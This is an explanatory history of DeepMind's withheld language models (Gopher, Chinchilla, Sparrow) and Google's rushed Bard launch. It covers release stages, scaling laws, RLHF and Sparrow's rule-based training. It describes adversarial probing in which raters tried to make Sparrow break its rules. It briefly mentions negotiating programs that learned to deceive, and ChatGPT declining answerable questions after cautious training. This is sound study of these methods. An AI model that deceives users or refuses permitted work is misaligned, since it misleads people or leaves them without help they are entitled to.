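# Why DeepMind held back its language models, 2020–2023, and how Google came to rush out Bard

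## Who were DeepMind and Google Brain, and what does it mean to release a language model?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Between late 2020 and the end of 2022, its researchers built some of the strongest language models in the world and described them in papers, but did not let the public use them. Google had another AI laboratory, Google Brain, in California. Google also kept its own conversational model, LaMDA, almost entirely inside the company. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI, a much smaller company in San Francisco, put its chatbot ChatGPT on the web. Google announced a rival called Bard within ten weeks, and in April 2023 it merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind.

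### From text predictor to chatbot

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from enormous amounts of text, to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Repeating this produces a sentence, then a page. Training gradually adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers its predictions depend on, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) described a family of DeepMind models that ranged from 44 million parameters to 280 billion, the largest of which was named Gopher.

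A raw model of this kind continues whatever text it is given. It may well follow a question with five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. The easiest remedy is prompting, in which users write the opening of a document that would naturally continue with the answer they want. OpenAI (2020) told the first customers for its model GPT-3 that they could "program" it by showing it a few examples of a task. Rae and colleagues also used prompting to get Gopher to chat with no special training for dialogue, and in one exchange it discussed cell biology and gave a correct citation.

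Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, whereas prompting leaves them unchanged. OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT by combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It began with a model that had finished its main training in early 2022, and fine-tuned it on conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. The trainers then ranked several alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. A learning algorithm then adjusted the chatbot's parameters towards answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

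All of this takes far less data and computing power than training the raw model, so a laboratory with a strong raw model had already paid for the expensive part of building a chatbot.

RLHF makes a model more useful and polite, but it does not reliably make it truthful. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of a doctoral dissertation by one of its authors, gave three different answers, all wrong. Part of the cause is the prediction task. A network can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows none, and the training text doesn't label statements as true or false. Scoring makes the problem worse, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. On one factual test, OpenAI's o4-mini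 model got 24% of answers right and 75% wrong. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half the time.

OpenAI found, however, that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Gopher, like its rivals, could give wrong answers without any sign of doubt, as it did about a tennis champion and a famous equation in an exchange printed by Rae and colleagues. This was an awkward flaw for a company whose main product answers factual questions.

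### The steps between secrecy and full release

AI researchers often speak of "releasing" a paper, as Rae and colleagues did of theirs. But a paper lets nobody use the model, and the two acts need different words. Publication means describing a model. Release means letting people outside the company use it, through a product, a programming interface or a download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted models by how much access outsiders had, and placed Gopher at the "fully closed" end even though DeepMind had published a detailed study of it. (Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.)

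The public gets nothing from a model that a company uses only internally, unless the model improves one of the company's existing products. Competitors learn nothing about it unless staff talk or leave, and outsiders may not even know it exists.

A paper about a language model doesn't give the public access to it, but it can help competitors a good deal. Solaiman lists a technical account of the training process among the things that make replication easier, and notes that companies may withhold one for competitive reasons or for fear of misuse. Rivals also learn from a paper that an approach works, which can save them months of failed experiments. DeepMind's practice of publishing papers without releasing the models therefore helped other laboratories more than anyone else.

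The next step is a demonstration for invited testers, who type in text and read the model's replies while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can cut off anyone's access, although testers can still share screens and passwords. Competitors learn little beyond roughly how good the model is. Meta went further in November 2022, when it released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, with a public demonstration. It withdrew the demonstration within three days, after people pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation.

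A paid programming interface lets outside developers build the model into their own software. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way from June 2020, at first only to selected applicants. It reviewed each proposed application before launch and reserved the right to end access for uses such as spam or harassment. OpenAI gave this control as one reason for not handing over the model itself, and its need for money as another. Competitors also query such interfaces methodically. Solaiman reports that testing software from EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, was used to work out the undisclosed sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's interface.

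People can use a public product without any technical skill. ChatGPT was a free chat page, and OpenAI collected complaints from its users, offering prizes of up to $500 in credits for the best ones. After two years of giving outsiders access to its models, OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI had a commercial interest in believing this, but it is plausible, and it is a reason not to withhold a model indefinitely, since some faults show up only in use. Competitors mainly learn from a public product whether people want it.

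A developer that lets people download a model's weights hands over the model itself, the full set of its parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run it, alter it or strip out its filters, and a competitor can build on it directly. The developer cannot recall the copies, as it could withdraw a web page or an interface, and it has little means of seeing what people do with them. But a download is of little use to someone who cannot run the model, so an ordinary person gets more from a free chat page. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of about $200,000.

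### Two laboratories under one parent

Alphabet is the parent company of Google, its largest business. Sundar Pichai became chief executive of Google in 2015 and of Alphabet in 2019. Google Brain, which started in 2011, was part of Google's research division, Google Research, under the engineer Jeff Dean. Google Research developed the transformer, the network design that Gopher, GPT-3 and ChatGPT all use (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*).

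Alphabet kept DeepMind outside Google, among its "Other Bets", a group that also included the self-driving car company Waymo and the health company Verily. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2022), its annual report to American regulators, describes these as including earlier-stage technologies "further afield from our core Google business". DeepMind stayed in that category until the start of 2023, according to Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics in our Q1 2023* (2023). 9to5Google (2023) reported the move on 2 February. It was an accounting change, but Alphabet justified it by citing DeepMind's growing collaboration with the rest of the group.

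Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, reports that Google bought DeepMind for $400 million and that the laboratory ran largely independently on its parent's money and hardware. A former employee told Smith that DeepMind had in effect "bought academia", and that the early idea was to do research without any need to make money. DeepMind did earn revenue, much of it by selling services to other parts of Alphabet. It became famous for AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love write that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct application in Google's products.

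Hassabis, a former chess prodigy with a doctorate in neuroscience, led the laboratory throughout. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) tells his story, drawing on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. Hassabis then ran the merged unit until August 2026, when he became chairman and Dean announced that he was leaving Google, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

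DeepMind operated at arm's length from Google but was not independent of it. DatacenterDynamics reports that in 2021 Google rejected a request from DeepMind's founders for a legal structure like that of a nonprofit. It also describes DeepMind and Brain as rivals for attention and resources, with Brain giving higher priority to commercial use.

Google owned the products that could bring a model to a mass audience, including Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, the Android phone system and the Chrome browser. People made trillions of searches a year, and Google earned most of its money from the advertising these products carried. It also owned the cloud business that could have sold access to a model through a programming interface. DeepMind could release a model through any of these only if Google's managers agreed.

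A language model did not need Google's products to be released, however. OpenAI had no search engine, browser or phone, and it released ChatGPT on its own website. DeepMind itself had shared a database of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with researchers around the world. Google's ownership of the products can explain why no DeepMind chatbot appeared in Search, but not why DeepMind didn't put one on its own website.

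### From GPT-3 to the merger

DeepMind had recently introduced its own chatbot, Sparrow, when ChatGPT appeared. The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, noted that Sparrow was also trained with human feedback and could look things up on the internet. The practical difference was that anyone with a free OpenAI account could use ChatGPT.

| Date | Event | Outside access to the model |
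|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3 in a paper | None |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens a programming interface to GPT-3 | Selected applicants |
| 22 September 2020 | OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft | Microsoft, for its own products |
| Late 2020 | DeepMind trains Gopher | None |
| May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA | None |
| 8 December 2021 | DeepMind publishes its work on Gopher | None |
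| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes Chinchilla, a smaller and stronger model | None |
| August 2022 | Google opens AI Test Kitchen, an app with limited LaMDA demonstrations | Small groups from a waiting list |
| September 2022 | DeepMind publishes Sparrow | None |
| November 2022 | Meta opens and withdraws its Galactica demonstration | Anyone, for under three days |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Anyone with a free account |
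| December 2022 | Google's management reportedly declares a "code red" | – |
| 2 February 2023 | Alphabet announces that DeepMind will leave Other Bets | – |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, which runs on LaMDA | Selected testers |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Paying subscribers, and developers from a waiting list |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard | People on a waiting list in the US and UK |
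| 20 April 2023 | Pichai and Hassabis announce the merger | – |

There are three competing explanations for why DeepMind held back its language models. One is concern for safety. DeepMind's researchers knew that their models produced falsehoods and stereotypes, and according to this explanation, they judged the models unfit for the public. Alongside Gopher, they published a list of 21 risks, and Rae and colleagues promised that the laboratory would "remain cautious and thoughtful". If safety was the reason, release should have depended on progress with those known faults.

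Another explanation is that Google feared for its reputation and its search business, which would mean that managers in California made the decision, rather than DeepMind in London. A chatbot that states falsehoods could harm Google more than it would harm a start-up, and one that answers questions well could draw people away from the search pages that carry Google's advertisements. These fears would also explain the caution over LaMDA, which did not belong to DeepMind.

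The remaining explanation is research strategy, which would mean DeepMind made hardly any decision to withhold its models. The company was pursuing scientific results and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Language models were one of several lines of research, and DeepMind was not aiming to build a public chatbot. If this explanation is right, the company should have had no finished product waiting for permission to launch.

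All three explanations could be partly true, and true of different people. The weeks after 30 November 2022 are especially useful for telling them apart, because the models had much the same faults in December as in October, while the threat to Search was new. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the code red to fear for that business.

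## What did DeepMind build, and what did it keep back?

DeepMind finished training Gopher around the end of 2020 and announced it on 8 December 2021. Over the next nine months it described Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and outperformed it on nearly every test, and Sparrow, a web-searching chatbot built on Chinchilla. How good these systems were matters because poor performance would have been reason enough to hold them back.

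### Gopher and the year before publication

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, *Scaling Language Models*, 2021). The text came from MassiveText, a collection of web pages, books, news articles and computer code that DeepMind had put together over several months of 2020. The team used only about an eighth of the collection's roughly 2.35 trillion tokens, which turned out to be a mistake, though a common one at the time.

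In the appendices, the team dated the model to December 2020 on its model card, a standard form for recording a model's purpose and known faults. They also reported, when calculating carbon emissions, that training took 920 hours in November and December 2020 at a Google data centre in Georgia. That is just over 38 days, so training must have started by about 23 November, very soon after the team gathered its web pages that month. DeepMind published almost a year later.

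DeepMind clearly spent some of that year on research. The team put Gopher through 152 tests and was still holding conversations with the model in the autumn of 2021, since one published conversation is about that September's US Open tennis championship. Computing power was probably not the bottleneck, because all the tests together used less than 1% of the computing used for training. DeepMind also published two companion papers on the same day, one containing the list of 21 risks and the other describing RETRO, a design that retrieves passages from a database while generating text.

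Whatever its cause, the delay led outsiders to underestimate how far the field had come. In September 2021, forecasters on a prediction platform predicted, on average, that the best AI score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher, which had already existed for about nine months, scored 60.0%. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and the estimate for human experts was 89.8%.

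Of the 152 tests, 124 had published results for other language models, and Gopher beat the best of those results on 100 tests, or 81% of the 124. The other models included Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and Megatron-Turing, from Microsoft and Nvidia. Both appeared in 2021, while Gopher was still unpublished, and Megatron-Turing was nearly twice Gopher's size. On a reading test for high-school pupils, Gopher got 71.6% of answers right, against 47.9% for the previous best language model and 69.4% for people recruited online.

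Gopher was strongest at general knowledge and reading comprehension, which are fairly close to what people want from a search engine. It was much weaker at mathematics, logic and common sense. On some tests in these areas, including high-school mathematics, it did worse than smaller models that the same team had trained on the same text.

### Talking to Gopher

Gopher did not behave like a chatbot by default. When the team typed "What am I thinking?" in separate attempts, it produced a diary entry by someone lying awake after midnight, a passage about the Golden Globes, and a string of questions about where the writer was headed.

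To make Gopher hold a conversation, the team wrote an introduction describing a polite, knowledgeable assistant, then both sides of a sample conversation. The software added each new user message to the end of this text, followed by a label marking Gopher's turn, and stopped the model when it began writing the user's next line. The introduction took up about 800 of the 2,048 tokens Gopher could process at once.

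The results were uneven. In one conversation, Gopher correctly named several mathematical descriptions of black holes, then said that 15 times 7 is 5. In another, it offered to look up the history of Prague Castle, although it could not look anything up. In a third, it named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 women's US Open, which Emma Raducanu won. It also denied that South America has any French-speaking countries, overlooking French Guiana, and said that e^(iπ) + 1 is 2, when it is 0. When asked, it said it had no uncertainty about these answers.

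The right reply to the tennis question was "I don't know", because the team had gathered Gopher's training text by November 2020, before anyone had won in 2021. Osaka had won in 2020. Rae and colleagues described both successes and failures as common, but only "anecdotally", so these transcripts show what could go wrong and not how often it did.

The team then fine-tuned Gopher, training it further on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue. They found this text by searching their web data for pages laid out like an interview transcript, with two speakers strictly alternating. People compared replies from this version with replies from the prompted one. In 1,400 ratings, they preferred the fine-tuned version 50% of the time, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the extra training had made no detectable difference.

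This surprised the team, but interview transcripts show a model what a conversation looks like, and the written introduction had already done that. Neither version had gone through RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show that Gopher was as good a chatbot as it could have been.

DeepMind said it had no plans to turn Gopher into a commercial product (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*). "That's not the focus right now," said Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research.

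### Chinchilla and the shortage of training text

Gopher would have been expensive to run as a service, and the team spent part of 2021 looking for ways to shrink models like it. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. A distilled model with 1.4 billion parameters beat an ordinary model of that size but did much worse than the 7.1-billion-parameter model it imitated. Pruning, which deletes the least important connections in the network, could remove only about 20–30% of a model before accuracy fell noticeably.

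A better solution was to train a smaller model on more text from the start. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how a laboratory should divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. Developers had largely followed Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended in 2020 that a laboratory with ten times as much computing power make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher differ a lot in size, but their developers trained all three on about 300 billion tokens.

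Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million parameters to over 16 billion. In one set of experiments, they trained models of many sizes on the same computing budget, giving the smaller models more text. As size increased, error fell and then rose, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest used up the budget before they had processed enough text. The team repeated this for nine budgets and extended the trend in the best model size to larger budgets.

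"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a laboratory with ten times the computing power should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. One of the paper's estimates was that the best model for Gopher's computing power would have 67 billion parameters and be trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. A model as large as Gopher would only have been the right choice with about 17 times as much computing power and 5.9 trillion tokens of training text.

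The earlier advice was wrong partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if the rate is low by the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some of their measurements partway through, while the rate was still high. These measurements underestimated how well a model could do in a run planned to be short, which helped to bias the estimates towards larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations by training a model of each recommended size with the same modest amount of computation. Their model, with 2.8 billion parameters, beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed the earlier advice.

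They also fitted a formula to their results. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

A model has a low loss if it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The constant E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The next term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

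As a rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Applying the two formulas to both models gives the following.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
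| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher's shortage of text added almost five times as much to its predicted loss as its limited size did. Cutting the model to a quarter of Gopher's size adds 0.031 to the predicted loss, and Chinchilla's extra text takes off 0.088. By this rule of thumb, Chinchilla used about 17% more computing power than Gopher, but that explains little of the gap, because training Gopher on 17% more text would have lowered its predicted loss by only about 0.01.

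The constants are less reliable than the general finding. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed the original data and got different values. The original paper's methods also disagreed with each other. The fitted formula put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, while another method put it at 67 billion. The team also gave one of the formula's exponents a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which is suspiciously narrow for a fit to a few hundred training runs.

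DeepMind built Chinchilla and tested it, so the case for the model doesn't rest on the formula. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. On a collection of 62 more unusual tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and scored lower on only four. It also answered 31.5% of a set of real search questions correctly from memory, against Gopher's 24.5%. The training text had been available since 2020, because the team used MassiveText with slightly altered proportions.

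The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind trained only one model of each kind at this scale and changed a few other details, including the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. But the gains are broad and match the predictions from the smaller experiments.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but its output was about as toxic. The team generated 25,000 pieces of text from Chinchilla and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. The average was 0.087, almost the same as Gopher's 0.081. If DeepMind was concerned about offensive output, Chinchilla's better predictions did not address that concern.

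Chinchilla needed much less computing power and memory to run, though. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so it took roughly 140 billion operations with Chinchilla and 560 billion with Gopher. The whole model also has to fit in the chips' memory. At two bytes per parameter, Gopher's parameters fill 560 gigabytes and need at least 33 of the processor cores on which DeepMind trained it, while Chinchilla's fit on nine. A developer trains a model once but has to run it for every reply. A service built on Gopher would have used as much computing power on users as on training after about 900 billion tokens, a total that a popular product could reach.

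Later developers trained their models on even more data per parameter than Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users can gain by training a small model for far longer. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla ratio, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

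By March 2022, DeepMind had Chinchilla, a model that outperformed GPT-3 with well under half as many parameters. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for almost two years, so the cost of serving Chinchilla can't have been what kept DeepMind from releasing it.

### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Chinchilla still only continued text. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues turned it into an assistant called Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They used RLHF with two additions. They asked people about specific rules instead of harm in general, and they let the model show evidence for its answers.

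They started by prompting Chinchilla much as the earlier team had prompted Gopher. The example conversation in the prompt had two extra speakers, one that wrote search queries and one that supplied the results. When the model produced a query, the software sent it to Google Search, took a passage of up to 500 characters from one of the resulting pages and added it to the conversation. Chinchilla then wrote its reply with the passage as part of its input, and the user saw the passage beside the reply.

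The team also wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats, financial advice, and claims to have feelings or religious beliefs. They drew many of the rules from published research on harmful language, because the prompted model rarely produced harmful text unless people provoked it. They also consulted an in-house lawyer about legal, financial and medical advice.

Paid raters then supplied two sorts of judgement. In the preference task, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies, typically two with evidence and two without. For replies with evidence, they also judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. In adversarial probing, each rater received one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and recorded whether it had. Raters got the model to break a rule more often when they were given that rule than when they were looking for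 anything harmful, and they rarely thought to ask for financial advice unless told to.

The team used these judgements to train two kinds of reward model, both adapted from Chinchilla. The preference model gave each reply a score like a chess rating. For replies with scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The rule model took a conversation and one of the rules, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule.

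The team first fine-tuned Chinchilla on conversations that raters had liked and that followed the rules. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model wrote one reply at a time, and the team adjusted its parameters to raise a reward. The reward added the preference score to the average of the rule scores, with smaller terms for being concise and correctly formatted. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point, since otherwise it might have repeated one high-scoring reply. The conversations it replied to came from earlier sessions with raters, a set of questions, and hostile questions that Chinchilla had generated. Sparrow also extended these conversations to as many as 12 turns by playing both user and assistant.

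After training improved the model, the team gave it back to the raters, who chose among its replies and attacked it again. The team used their new judgements to train the next round of reward models.

The best version of Sparrow took one more step whenever it replied. It generated eight candidates, four without searching and four from different search results, and displayed the one with the highest combined score:

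score = e^P / (e^P + e^M) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here P is the candidate's preference score, M is the average preference score, and each r is the estimated probability that the candidate follows one of the n rules. Taking the nth root makes the penalty for breaking a single rule fairly small. With 23 rules, a candidate that is almost certain to break one (r = 0.01) and certain to follow the rest loses only about 18% of its score, so it could still be selected if raters would like it very much.

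This step also took a lot of computation. Generating eight replies with Chinchilla takes about twice as many operations as generating one with Gopher, even before scoring, so the best version of Sparrow needed more computation per reply than Gopher despite using a smaller model.

### How close Sparrow was to being a product

When Sparrow answered a factual question and gave evidence, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. The figure was 61% for the prompted version of Chinchilla when the team made it search every time. Sparrow gave evidence for 84% of the replies that raters thought needed it, so roughly two thirds of those replies had adequate support. On a separate set of single questions, a version that always searched reached only 54%.

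An answer supported by a web page can still be wrong, because the page itself may be wrong. Some of the researchers who built Sparrow therefore checked 100 ordinary conversations against outside sources, and rated around 80% of its factual answers true or mostly true. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged the check's limits, and added that anyone trying to find wrong answers could easily do so.

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. These were deliberate attacks, so the figure for ordinary users would presumably have been lower. But each rater worked alone on an assigned rule, whereas members of the public share tricks that work. Training also did not improve Sparrow's compliance with some of the rules that matter most to a public service, including those against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes and insults. This was partly because the team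 had protected raters by collecting fewer attacks on distressing subjects, and because Google Search often returned persuasive pages in support of a bad answer.

The rules also had gaps. When the team asked raters to look for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a problem that none of the specific rules covered.

Reinforcement learning also made Sparrow lean more towards stereotypes across many replies, even though each reply could obey the rule against them. The team measured this with questions about people from different social groups, including some questions that gave too little information to answer. On a scale where 0 means no lean and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, the average for these unanswerable questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of the 11 categories. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow answering more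 often when it should have declined. Rewarding replies that people like can teach a model to guess, and its guesses then follow the patterns in its training text.

DeepMind's researchers wrote that Sparrow's rules "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage", and that they had chosen the rules to test a method, without trying to cover every risk. They also reported that Sparrow could use only one passage of evidence at a time, often copied the passage's wording directly, and did not try to judge whether a source was trustworthy.

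Still, Sparrow was a working system that could answer follow-up questions and cite current web pages. Paid raters held live conversations with it and described it as trustworthy or very trustworthy in about 69% of them. On this evidence, it was ready for a limited trial with invited users who knew its faults. A public launch would have required either months more work on the rules or a willingness to let the public find the remaining problems. OpenAI chose the second course with ChatGPT two months later.

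### What outsiders received

What DeepMind published differed a little from one system to the next.

| System | What DeepMind published | Weights | Outside access | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Design, training settings, test results, the chat introduction and sample conversations | Not released | None | MassiveText described but not distributed |
| Chinchilla | The scaling method and formula, training settings, test results and a list of the trained models | Not released | None | MassiveText again, with the new proportions published |
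| Sparrow | The rules, prompts, training method and test results | Not released | Paid raters only | Conversations from the accuracy check released, with the researchers' ratings |

The Gopher team also withheld the software that cleaned and filtered the training text, although they explained the steps. Outside researchers could not run their own tests on any of the three systems. However, anyone could read the conversations from Sparrow's accuracy check and dispute the grades.

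The model cards for Gopher and Chinchilla describe the intended users in the same words: "DeepMind researchers. We will not make this model available publicly." DeepMind attached no date or condition to this statement. In a separate entry on both cards, it advised against building applications on the model without further work on safety and fairness, but it never specified how much work would be enough.

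## Did concern for safety keep the models in the laboratory?

DeepMind introduced its chatbot Sparrow in September 2022 but did not let outsiders use it. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who helped build Sparrow, said DeepMind had not deployed it because it thought the chatbot had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types", according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. He said of business applications, "We're not close to there."

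This is the most direct evidence that concern for safety kept a model in the laboratory. It is stronger because it dates from two months before ChatGPT's release, when Irving had no rival's success to explain away. But he spoke only about Sparrow, and by then DeepMind had withheld Gopher for about 21 months. He also didn't say who had made the decision.

### The 21 risks

DeepMind's researchers were writing about the dangers of language models long before that interview. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. The researchers started work on it in autumn 2020, around the time DeepMind trained Gopher, and finished in summer 2021, several months before DeepMind announced the model. So the laboratory can't have put the list together at the last minute to accompany the announcement. Eleven of the paper's 23 authors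 also co-wrote the Gopher paper.

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and social groups |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information; correctly guessing private information; leaking or guessing sensitive information |
| Misinformation | False or misleading statements; material harm from bad information, for example in medicine or law; leading users into unethical or illegal acts |
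| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on a system that seems human; exploitation of users' trust; stereotypes implied by a chatbot's apparent gender or ethnicity |
| Automation, access and environment | Energy and water use; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access to the benefits |

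The team marked each risk as observed or anticipated, and traced many to their causes. A model trained on text containing slurs and stereotypes, for instance, will tend to produce them. Other harms occur only when someone sets out to cause them, and for those the team suggested regulation and keeping such people from using the model.

In one sentence of the report, Weidinger and colleagues came close to setting a rule about release. They wrote that a model "is not safe for deployment and use" if developers have not done enough to reduce harmful language. Gopher did poorly by that standard. Rae and colleagues found that their larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text, though the written introduction that turned Gopher into a polite assistant largely stopped this increase. The models also predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in the English associated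 with white Americans, and the gap did not close as the models grew.

Weidinger and colleagues also argued that the laboratories had to do much of the checking themselves, because few outsiders had access to the raw models and research turned into products too quickly for anyone else to catch the problems in time. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of many such classifications, used their list as a starting framework, partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited and partly because it included the kinds of risk that other lists had in common.

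Weidinger and colleagues wrote almost nothing about loss of control, the fear that people might be unable to direct or stop a very capable AI system. They limited the report's scope, expressly leaving out risks that depended on abilities several years away and risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They pointed readers to separate work on long-term risks, some of it by a co-author, Zac Kenton. They came closest to the subject when discussing manipulation, where they cited a 2017 experiment in which negotiating programs learned to deceive each other without being designed to. They also warned that failures are harder to detect in a model whose workings nobody understands. The dangers DeepMind documented in most detail were therefore the ordinary ones of a chatbot that insults people, misinforms them or helps a fraudster.

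"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" can't by itself justify withholding a model, because it states that it does not weigh the benefits. At least one of the 21 risks it lists, unequal access to those benefits, gets worse when a developer keeps its model private.

### A reason to build the models

In the discussion section of the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues explained why safety researchers would help build systems that they considered unfit for use. They called language models "a powerful tool for the development of safe artificial intelligence" and described this as a central motivation of their work.

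They reasoned that people explain what they want by talking, especially in subtle cases, so a machine that is supposed to do what people want has to be able to follow a discussion and explain itself. Several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems depend on these abilities. In debate, which Irving had helped to develop at OpenAI, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that a judge who could not work out the answer alone can still tell which side has the better argument. Other proposals use language to break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Researchers can't properly test these proposals on a model too weak to follow an argument.

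Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, raised the worry with Irving that his work was close to ordinary research on making AI more capable. Irving mostly agreed. Methods that get a model to do difficult things with only a little human guidance make the model more useful as well as easier to supervise. He said he had chosen to accept this trade-off, and that it was fair to say his work risked speeding up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. His candor makes his other statements about motive easier to believe.

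This argument fits DeepMind's behaviour fairly well. Studying debate requires a strong model and some paid participants, but not a public product. But Irving and Weidinger helped write the discussion section, so "a central motivation" may describe their own reasons better than those of the executives who paid for the computing power.

The same section also contains an argument that points towards release. Rae and colleagues believed that developers could tackle many harms better "downstream", after the main training, than by trying to make the raw model harmless from the start. Their reasons were practical:

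- A laboratory trains a large model rarely, because of the cost, so a mistake made in that training is slow to correct. Fine-tuning and monitoring can change in response to new information.
- What counts as safe depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation system may need to preserve it in order to be accurate.
- One model can do several jobs. Developers may want the same model to write polite replies and to recognise rude ones, and it will be worse at recognising them if they have removed all the rude text from its training.

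DeepMind's researchers listed "controlled or staged release strategies" among the downstream measures, and accepted that they shared responsibility for any application that used Gopher. They also admitted that whether downstream fixes would work was an empirical question, and that if they didn't, the mistakes would stay until somebody trained a new model. On this view, the natural course was to fix what could be fixed, give a few people access, watch what happened and widen access slowly, but DeepMind took only the first of these steps.

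### Using one model to attack another

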